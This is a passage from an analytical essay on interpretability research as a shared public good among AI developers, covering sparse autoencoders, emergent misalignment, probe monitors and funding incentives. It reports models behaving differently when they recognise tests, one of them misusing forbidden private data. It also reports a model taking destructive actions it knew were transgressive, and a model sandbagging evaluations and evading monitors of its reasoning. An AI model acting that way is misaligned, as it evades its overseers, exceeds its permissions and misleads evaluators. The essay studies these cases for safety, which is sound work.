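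People also carry knowledge between organisations, including practical skills that papers leave out. Tom McGrath, one of Bau's co-authors, worked at Google DeepMind before he co-founded Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of an early paper on sparse autoencoders (2023), co-wrote Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). So did Callum McDougall, who led the work on Gemma Scope 2 at Google. These author lists show the same few people contributing to several organisations' work within two years, though they don't show who employed them.

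A second developer learns of the result through these channels. Whether the finding applies to that developer's model depends on how similar the two models are internally.

### Evidence that models have similar features

Universality is the idea that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits. Huh and colleagues proposed a broad version in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which suggests that models trained on similar data may come to organise their representations in related ways. For example, two models could use entirely different numbers for "cat", "dog" and "car" and still both place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "car". Koepke and colleagues challenged the extent of this convergence in 2026. Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns the overall arrangement of concepts, and a safety team would need something more specific, such as a particular feature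 it can find in its own model.

One way to look for shared features is to train a dictionary on each model separately and then pair up features that are active on the same text. This typically pairs only a minority of them. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tried training one dictionary for several models together. They used four models of around a billion weights each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, and proceeded as follows:

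1. They gave all four models the same text and lined up the recordings, since each model splits text into tokens differently.
2. Each model got its own encoder and decoder, but all four used the same numbered list of features. If feature 512 stood for legal citations in one model, it was supposed to stand for them in the others.
3. In half of the training steps, the models chose the active features jointly. In the other half, one randomly chosen model chose for all of them, so that each would learn to use the dictionary alone.
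4. Training penalised errors in reconstructing each model's activity, both from its own feature strengths and from those of the other models.

When used alone for each model, the shared dictionary accounted for an average of 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity, only slightly less than the 83.1% for dictionaries made for each model separately. For each token, 128 features were selected independently for each model, and an average of 59 were common to all four. The median correlation between the same feature's strengths in two models was 0.785.

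One objection is obvious: the training procedure rewarded this agreement. As a further test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached models that had not been used to build it. Hunyuan-1.8B, from the Chinese company Tencent, did as well with the shared features as with its own dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a rather different architecture, did 97% as well. The procedure also trained the new models to pick the same features as the original four. However, the encoder, which converts a model's activity into features, is a very simple function, so it could succeed only if the relevant information was already easy to read from that activity.

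The models seem to share many features but use them somewhat differently. For 88 of the 90 features checked, one description fitted all four models. Ognev and colleagues then scored how closely each feature was tied to particular inputs and to particular outputs, and the correlations between models were only 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. So a developer who reads that a rival's model has a feature for flattery, say, has good reason to look for one in their own, but can't assume that suppressing it will have the same effect. The evidence also comes only from small models, English text and one depth in each network.

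Some evidence comes from larger models too. As mentioned earlier, the two-step route from Dallas to Austin that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku also turned up in Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes an experiment on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. These models sometimes switch into Chinese while answering in another language. In all five, a feature for Chinese grew steadily stronger over the tokens before the switch, and subtracting its direction made switches less frequent. Language is an easy case, since a model that writes Chinese must represent Chinese somehow. There is much less reason to expect every model to represent deception in the same way.

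### Different random seeds give different features

Universality has a more basic difficulty, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't find the same set of features twice, even in the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order. They changed only the seed, a number that determines the random weights training starts from.

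The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder directions and when they compared decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. The share was 42% of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

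Many of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but it had no counterpart in the second dictionary. One training run therefore misses meaningful features, so a safety team can't take the absence of a worrying feature from its dictionary as evidence that the model lacks it.

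The result depends on the dictionary's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that dictionaries trained from different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose point out that those dictionaries were smaller and used the older design with a sparsity penalty. They also found more overlap with that design than with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which suggests that scale may not produce a definitive list of features.

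*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a new training run. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of wording, and removing one made little difference. Groups of unstable features also tended to cover the same region of the activity in every run but divide it differently, as one map might use north and east and another north-east and north-west. The features that matter most on average are therefore also the most reproducible, but this is less reassuring for safety, since a feature that matters only in rare, dangerous situations would contribute very little to an average.

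The seed experiments used the same model throughout, so the disagreement between dictionaries comes from the tool. A mismatch between two companies' dictionaries therefore doesn't show that their models differ. Apparent matches can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains why another group had been able to match features across Gemma's layers. Gemma Scope 2 includes some autoencoders trained from different seeds, so outsiders can check for this effect. A finding that researchers have confirmed by intervening in the model, as in the Dallas experiment, is a better candidate for transfer to other developers' models than an entry in a list of features.

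### How sparse dictionary learning spread

Groups working on sparse autoencoders cited what they borrowed, so the method's history is well documented. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the large AI companies, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic both published the method for language models, using a sparsity penalty. The timing suggests that the idea would have appeared even if one group had lacked funding, so either group's spending probably added less value than the idea itself.

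OpenAI took up the method next. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024), Leo Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on the small, open GPT-2 and on GPT-4. They introduced the TopK design for language models and a training term that reduces the number of features that never become active. People outside OpenAI could use the design immediately, but a dictionary for GPT-4 would have been of little use to them because they couldn't record the model's activity.

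Lieberum and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for building Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024. Academic researchers had mostly worked with small models because dictionaries for larger ones were expensive, and much of the industrial work was on models that nobody else could examine. The Google team borrowed training details from Anthropic and OpenAI. It contributed a design in which a feature counts as active only above a learned threshold, and it provided dictionaries for every layer of two open models.

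Other researchers soon used the free dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lists studies that used them to examine hallucination, secrets that a model knows but doesn't reveal, and ways to train safer models. Kantamneni and colleagues also relied mainly on the dictionaries for their tests, which had largely negative results. Those results were also a spillover, because they could save other developers from spending money on a use of the method that doesn't work.

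Some of the benefit then came back to Google. The second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025), adopted cross-layer transcoders from Anthropic and a method by Braun and colleagues for tuning features to the model's predictions. It also used a training technique that Google DeepMind credits with fixing certain flaws found in the first release. On Gemma 3 1B, it confirmed Anthropic's finding that cross-layer transcoders produce simpler graphs than single-layer transcoders.

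By 2026, the method had spread to other fields and countries. In March, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied the TopK design to Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. The features reflected known biology but contained little about which genes control which. Recording Geneformer's activity ran on Apple chips and filled a few hundred gigabytes, so a small group could do it.

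In May, the Qwen team released dictionaries for seven of its own models, two for each layer, or 544 in total. It cited the 2023 papers, used the TopK design and copied OpenAI's extra training term with the same weight. The team's main addition was to use features while training models:

- **Unwanted language switching.** After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese unexpectedly in 0.81% of its answers. When the team also penalised activity in the features for Chinese, the rate fell to 0.22%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%. The team tested this method on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models too.
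- **Safety training data.** The team wrote training examples aimed at safety-related features that existing data seldom activated. With 4,000 real and 4,000 such examples, Qwen3-8B handled 77.75% of harmful and harmless test requests correctly, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples. All of the gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The success rate of attacks rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

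In three years, the method spread from two groups in 2023 to at least three large developers that compete with Anthropic, one of them Chinese, and each published improvements that the others could use. This is a favourable case because all of these organisations chose to publish, and none could have kept the basic idea to itself once the 2023 papers were out.

### The cost of applying a method again

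A developer that adopts a published method doesn't have to invent it, but still needs the computing power and storage to apply it. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. Google DeepMind also put the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, though the project also covered the 2B model and parts of the 27B model. The recordings of internal activity took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space, roughly the size of a million copies of the English Wikipedia.

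Most of this cost came from covering so many places in the models. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's older AI chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,000 features. Such a dictionary needed 8 billion tokens, so training it took:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.95 million batches

1.95 million × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds, or about 24 hours

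Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and the team recorded activity at three places in each. Training one dictionary for each of these 126 places would occupy the same eight chips for about four months, not counting the computation needed to run Gemma and produce the recordings. The team also trained smaller dictionaries and several versions with different levels of sparsity. A research group with a narrow question about one layer, or one that studies a small model, can avoid most of this computation. For *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), each dictionary for GPT-2 Small took 20 hours on a single graphics processor, and covering the whole model took 48 dictionaries, or 960 processor-hours.

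Gemma 3 needed new dictionaries, which Google released as Gemma Scope 2. They required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first version, and the researchers trained over a trillion weights in total. Gemma Scope 2 also covered more models and included more resource-intensive cross-layer tools, so the increase doesn't measure how the resources needed for the same work grow from one generation to the next.

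A simple calculation shows how much sharing saves. Let F be the cost of inventing a method and c the cost of applying it to one model. If D developers have n models between them, the total cost is:

- D × F + n × c if each developer invents the method for itself
- F + n × c if the first one publishes it

If D developers would each spend F to develop the same method, publishing it saves (D − 1) × F. Publication doesn't reduce c, the cost of applying the method to each model. Suppose that F is 100, c is 20 and there are five developers. With 20 models between them, publication reduces the total cost from 900 to 500, a saving of 44%. With 100 models, it reduces the total from 2,500 to 2,100, a saving of 16%. The numbers are invented, but for any values, the percentage saved falls as developers release more models, because application makes up more of the total cost.

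Later research can reduce c, however, and other developers can use those improvements just as they can use the original method. Training a cross-layer transcoder would normally require computation that grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in each layer connect to every later one. McDougall and colleagues adapted code from OpenAI's Leo Gao to make the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also initialized the dictionaries for chat models from those for the corresponding base models instead of from random weights. With the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, each new model still needs its own trained encoder and decoder, but it can reuse the feature descriptions. A large collection of features needs millions of these descriptions.

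Who benefits from money spent on applying a method to a model depends on whether the model is open. Once someone has paid for a dictionary of an open model, every researcher who studies that model can use it, so the dictionary is close to a public good. A dictionary of a closed model helps almost nobody except the developer, even if the developer publishes it. Outsiders who are willing to pay to examine a closed model usually can't, because they need the developer's permission to record its activity.

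## Does this progress make AI systems more reliable across the industry?

A published method makes AI systems more reliable only if developers use it and it catches faults they would otherwise miss. This can happen when researchers explain a failure common to many models, when a developer examines a model before release, or when software monitors a model that customers are using. The gain in reliability is shared when one piece of research improves many developers' systems. The best evidence so far concerns monitoring, where Anthropic and Google have both tested probes on their commercial models. Protection against catastrophe is harder to share because it depends heavily on the least careful developer.

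### A failure that many models share

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with insecure code as the answer. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Companies routinely fine-tune models, and the wider change was not obvious from the insecure code.

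In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause. They found that training on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on wrong car-repair advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in the reasoning model o3-mini when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers without giving it any examples to imitate.

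They searched for the mechanism as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activity from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
3. They took 1,000 of the features that had risen and added each one's direction to the original model's activity, to see which made it misbehave.
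4. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and read the texts on which each was most active.

The strongest of the ten features was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Because a villain would give bad advice, they suggest, training on such advice makes the model more likely to imitate villains in other ways too.

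The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the test questions revealed misalignment only once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad, but the feature was already substantially more active at 5%. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on the misalignment test.

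Interpretability contributed less to fixing the misalignment than to diagnosing it. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues also advise developers to check the data they use near the end of training, which requires no knowledge of features. A developer with no interpretability staff can therefore benefit from the diagnosis.

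The failure occurs in many models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, in some cases with a very small adjustment to the weights. The explanation also seems to apply across models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning,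 which supports the idea that the fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model.

Because the researchers intervened in each model, the evidence that the finding transfers is fairly strong. Sparse autoencoders also did better here than in the detection tests described earlier. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the autoencoders than with simpler methods.

However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, they could reproduce it at will, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know about the problem would have had to work out which of those 100 features mattered. Wang and colleagues propose an early-warning system for developers, but they don't report one in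 use.

### Testing a model before release

Auditing a model before release is harder than this diagnosis because the auditors may not know what fault to look for. Wang and colleagues make this point, citing a 2025 auditing study by Marks and colleagues. Behavioural tests can also miss faults because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, shows how internal methods can help. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic compared the model at different stages of training and found that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" had become more active on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. The researchers then suppressed this feature and others related to recognising tests, and ran the scenarios again.

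The model misbehaved more often. In one scenario, it was under pressure to improve a content filter and had access to private user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature suppressed it trained on the data while stating that this violated the policy. Some of the model's good conduct in tests therefore depended on recognising that it was being tested, and researchers could not have learned this from its answers alone.

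Even with the features suppressed, the model misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. In 1,000 answers without suppression, the features only weakly predicted which ones would be misaligned. Anthropic notes that the result could occur without deliberate deception, since a suspicious scenario might remind the model of its ethical principles. The finding is more useful for improving the tests than for judging the model. Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests and recommended that audits of model internals become a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

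Anthropic has continued the practice. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of its 2026 work on Claude Mythos Preview, the company used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. Anthropic reported that the model's successor, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions might help a model that misunderstands a rule, but they would help much less if the model represents the rule correctly and breaks it anyway.

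Most of this evidence comes from one company. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that every frontier developer now has a team that tries to work out what its own models are doing, but having a team doesn't show how much it influences release decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* notes that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing might not be enough to rank their efforts, because the field lacks standard measures. Other developers can copy Anthropic's procedure from the system card, but they can't assume its conclusion applies to their own models, which may differ from Claude in how far they recognise tests.

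### Monitoring and repair in use

Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the training. Many developers therefore add a monitor that checks conversations for dangerous content. A second language model can do this well, but if it is as capable as the first, it may double the computation needed for every conversation. A probe needs much less because it reuses activity that the model already computes.

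In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe that reads every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues' own system, built at Anthropic, has two stages. A probe checks every exchange with the model for signs of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. They ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%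 for refusal.

The clearest gain is in cost. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier, and one-eighth of that of a two-stage system without a probe. The other improvements are less certain:

- **Refusals.** Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier Anthropic paper reported. However, they also give a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the previous system, and 0.036% for the two-stage system without a probe.
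- **Resistance to attack.** Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The two-stage system without a probe had 0.00878 such vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. At that rate, we would expect 198 × 0.00878 ≈ 1.7, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement.

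The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers. On about 7,000 attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers did.

Google DeepMind published its own experience in the same month. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in what users sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared a basic linear probe, a more elaborate probe that they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself with instructions to act as a classifier:

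| Error | Basic linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that another model had rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

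The basic probe misses almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose 50 malicious tokens each score 1 and 499,950 harmless ones each score 0. The average is 0.0001, barely different from a harmless prompt's. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which in this example is 1.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of every million requests are short attacks, the selected probe catches about 91 of them and wrongly flags about 7,000 harmless requests, so a second stage is valuable. When Kramár and colleagues passed the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was large. Running the probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model.

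These error rates come from test data, and Kramár and colleagues don't give rates for live traffic. They say their findings informed Google's successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, but they also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

The two projects are an unusually direct example of how one company's research can help another make its systems more reliable. Kramár and colleagues cite Anthropic's work, and they wrote their paper partly as a guide for other frontier developers. They also tested a probe design that uses a running average, taken from an earlier paper by Cunningham and colleagues. On Google's data, the design missed only 1.73% of attacks in very long prompts but wrongly flagged 13.55% of the harmless long ones, so although Google got the idea for free, it had to do more work before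 it could use it.

Both companies rely on probes, which are among the simplest methods in the field and predate sparse autoencoders. So far, the large investment in features and circuits has contributed more to understanding failures than to the monitors that protect users.

There is less evidence that researchers can use internal methods to repair models. The Federation of American Scientists describes two kinds of repair: editing a model to correct an outdated fact, and making it forget something dangerous or secret. Both can damage the model's other abilities. The federation hopes that a better understanding of how models store knowledge will reduce these side effects. The Qwen team's reduction in unwanted language switching is a more concrete example of repair, though the fault was mild.

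### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

The value of internal methods also depends on how well the alternatives work. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have another model check it, without knowing how the original model works internally.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in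 The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor its reasoning.

OpenAI says that most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide what it was doing, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company also found no sign that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text. But it concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

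Internal methods are more valuable when the alternative is weaker. For example, if monitoring written reasoning catches 90% of sabotage attempts and an internal monitor catches half of the rest, the internal monitor raises the total from 90% to 95%. If monitoring written reasoning catches only 60%, the same internal monitor raises the total from 60% to 80%, a contribution four times as large. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the internal monitor is as good at catching the attempts the other monitor misses as the ones it catches.

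The need for internal methods has grown, but the ones described earlier still leave much of a model's computation unexplained. VandeHei and Allen report that Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests the company's alignment work, wrote that auditing was becoming very hard and would need new techniques, possibly based on interpretability.

Some researchers were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, would encourage other companies to copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry-wide standard.

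### Why the least careful developer matters so much

Kokotajlo's concern is an example of a general problem that the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed long before modern AI. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what everyone contributes. He added the best-shot and weakest-link rules, which the first section introduced. Suppose that three parties contribute 8, 5 and 2 units:

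- Under the **sum** rule, society gets 8 + 5 + 2 = 15. Donations to a common research fund work like this.
- Under the **best-shot** rule, society gets the largest contribution, 8. A second explanation of emergent misalignment, for example, adds little to the first.
- Under the **weakest-link** rule, society gets the smallest contribution, 2.

If the first party raises its contribution from 8 to 20, society gets 27 under the sum rule and 20 under the best-shot rule, but still 2 under the weakest-link rule.

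Real cases can fall between these rules. In *Weak Links, Good Shots*, Cornes (2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot goods as extremes and also considers "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions matter more than high ones but don't alone determine how much of the good is provided. Safety from an AI catastrophe is probably a weaker-link good. Every developer's care matters because any of them could cause the disaster, but the least careful developer contributes most of the risk.

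Suppose there are five developers. Four of them each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the fifth has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5%. Now suppose that a new interpretability method halves the risk for any developer that uses it:

| Who adopts the method | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
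|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.5% |
| The four careful developers | 11.8% |
| Only the careless developer | 8.7% |
| All five | 6.9% |

Risk falls by almost 5 percentage points if only the careless developer adopts the safety method, but by less than 2 if only the other four do. The most careful developers are probably the most likely to adopt a safety method early, so the number of adopters can be a misleading measure of progress.

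Deliberate misuse is even closer to the weakest-link extreme, because attackers can choose which model to use. A probe that stops someone from planning a cyberattack with Gemini achieves little if an equally capable model has no monitor. For ordinary faults, however, partial adoption brings a roughly proportional gain, because customers benefit when their company's assistant makes fewer mistakes, whatever other companies do.

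The rules also affect how much people contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) argued that free-riding should be least common for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods, and its experiments supported this. Each party can wait for another to provide a best-shot good, but nobody can make up for a party that does too little towards a weakest-link good, so anyone who wants that good has a strong reason to contribute. This suggests that developers would be more willing to adopt safety methods than to pay for inventing them.

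That argument depends on every developer valuing safety enough to bear the cost. A company that doubts the risk, or expects others to suffer most of the harm, may take little care. Under a strict weakest-link rule, its competitors would gain nothing by being more careful than it is.

### Obstacles to adoption

Monitoring has costs beyond those of applying any published method. Google needed cybersecurity experts to collect and label examples of attacks. Kramár and colleagues found that an existing probe design performed well when trained directly on very long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Their new designs, which other developers can copy, avoided most of that expense. Developers must also train a new probe for each new model.

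A company that runs its own model can put a probe on every conversation, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. Changes to the weights themselves, such as the fine-tuning that reversed emergent misalignment, are included in the download, although users can fine-tune the model again.

Outsiders can't check whether the developer of a closed model uses these methods well. Without the company's permission, they can't repeat Anthropic's experiment on recognising tests or look for a toxic persona in Astra. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies, interpretability groups and US agencies sign research agreements to test systems meant for high-stakes uses. That would give more people access, though only to the systems an agreement covers.

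### The danger of relying on one tool

Wide adoption can also create false confidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of that model, points out that Anthropic's evaluator models came largely from the same family as Opus 4.8. If the evaluators share its assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The same could happen to the industry if every developer used the same interpretability tool. Suppose three developers' models share a flaw, and each developer's tool has a 10% chance of missing it. If the tools fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and in all other cases at least one developer finds the flaw and can warn the others. If all three use one tool that fails in the same way on every model, the chance that they all miss it is 10%, a hundred times as high.

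Sharing a method saves money, but it can cause every developer to miss the same problems. A second method is most useful when it makes different errors from the first, as the probe did in Anthropic's system, even if it is no more accurate on its own.

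## Would developers fund enough of it on their own?

Developers already pay for a good deal of interpretability research and give much of it away. Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper defining collective consumption goods also offered a standard for how much spending is enough. By that standard, self-interested developers would spend far too little on research that they all share. Real companies also have private reasons to do the research, but these are much stronger for research on everyday faults than on rare catastrophes.

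### How much research is worth paying for

A family should keep buying rice until the next bag is worth only what it costs. Nobody else eats that bag, so nobody else's benefit matters. A public good benefits everyone at once, so Samuelson added up what one more unit is worth to each person. The best amount is the one at which:

sum of everyone's marginal benefits = marginal cost

The marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to somebody, and the marginal cost is what it costs to produce.

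Suppose that five developers spend a total of G million dollars on safety research and publish all of it. Each gains 100 ln(G) million dollars, whoever paid, where ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal benefit to each developer is 100/G, so returns diminish as total spending grows. Another million dollars of research is worth 2 million to each developer when G = 50, but half a million when G = 200.

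- If each developer considers only its own gain, it pays for more research as long as 100/G is greater than 1. Spending stops at **G = 100**.
- If the five count one another's gains, they continue until 5 × 100/G = 1, which gives **G = 500**.
- If the public gains a further 500 ln(G), the total marginal benefit is 1,000/G, and the best amount is **G = 1,000**.

On their own, the developers fund a fifth of what would be best for them as a group and a tenth of what would be best for everyone. Adding developers would not increase total spending. With ten, it would still be 100, while the amount best for them as a group would rise to 1,000.

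In the example, the developers might pay 20 each, or one might pay the whole 100. But if one developer gains more from the research than the others do, it can end up paying for all of it. Suppose one gains twice as much as the others, 200 ln(G). It keeps paying until G = 200. The others pay nothing, because at that point another million dollars of research is worth only half a million to each of them.

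The example assumes that everyone can use each result immediately, although applying a method to a new model costs money. It also assumes that developers know what the research is worth, and that its value grows with the logarithm of G. If the marginal benefit fell with the square of G instead, the joint optimum would be √5, or about 2.2, times what the developers fund, rather than five times. The omissions that matter most for real companies are any benefit that only the payer receives and any loss that a developer suffers when its rivals improve.

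### Reasons to pay anyway

Developers have a commercial reason to fix everyday faults that customers notice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucination, in which a model presents something it has made up as fact. Hallucinations discourage banks and other cautious customers from using AI in important work, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large competitive advantage. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems and argues that insurance could correct what the market neglects, but he accepts that the market already rewards developers for fixing hallucinations.

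Even for everyday faults, though, a developer may not collect the full value of its work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, imagines competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one developer's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. The agencies then negotiate their fees with the developer, decide how much extra training to pay for themselves, and compete for customers. An agency's cost per unit of sales is:

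cost = a + b/N^β

Here N is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the cost of the remaining faults, and β sets how fast training removes them. With β = 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the cost of faults.

Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that lowers its costs this way takes business from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. The developer may spend too little, because its training improves every agency's chatbot but it recovers only part of that value through fees. The model covers only common, low-impact errors, not catastrophes.

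A company also needs its own researchers to make use of other people's results, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Someone has to test a published method on the company's own data and often improve it, as Google's team found with Anthropic's probe design. A team hired to keep up with the field will also produce some original research.

Safety work can also attract staff and protect a company's reputation. Developers partly share a reputation, though, which weakens the reputational motive. Trout points out that a company that takes fewer precautions benefits from its competitors' higher standards. An accident at one company can likewise harm the others. The public and regulatory backlash after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 affected each country's whole nuclear industry, and Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. A developer that prevents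 a comparable AI accident also protects its competitors, but they don't pay it for that protection.

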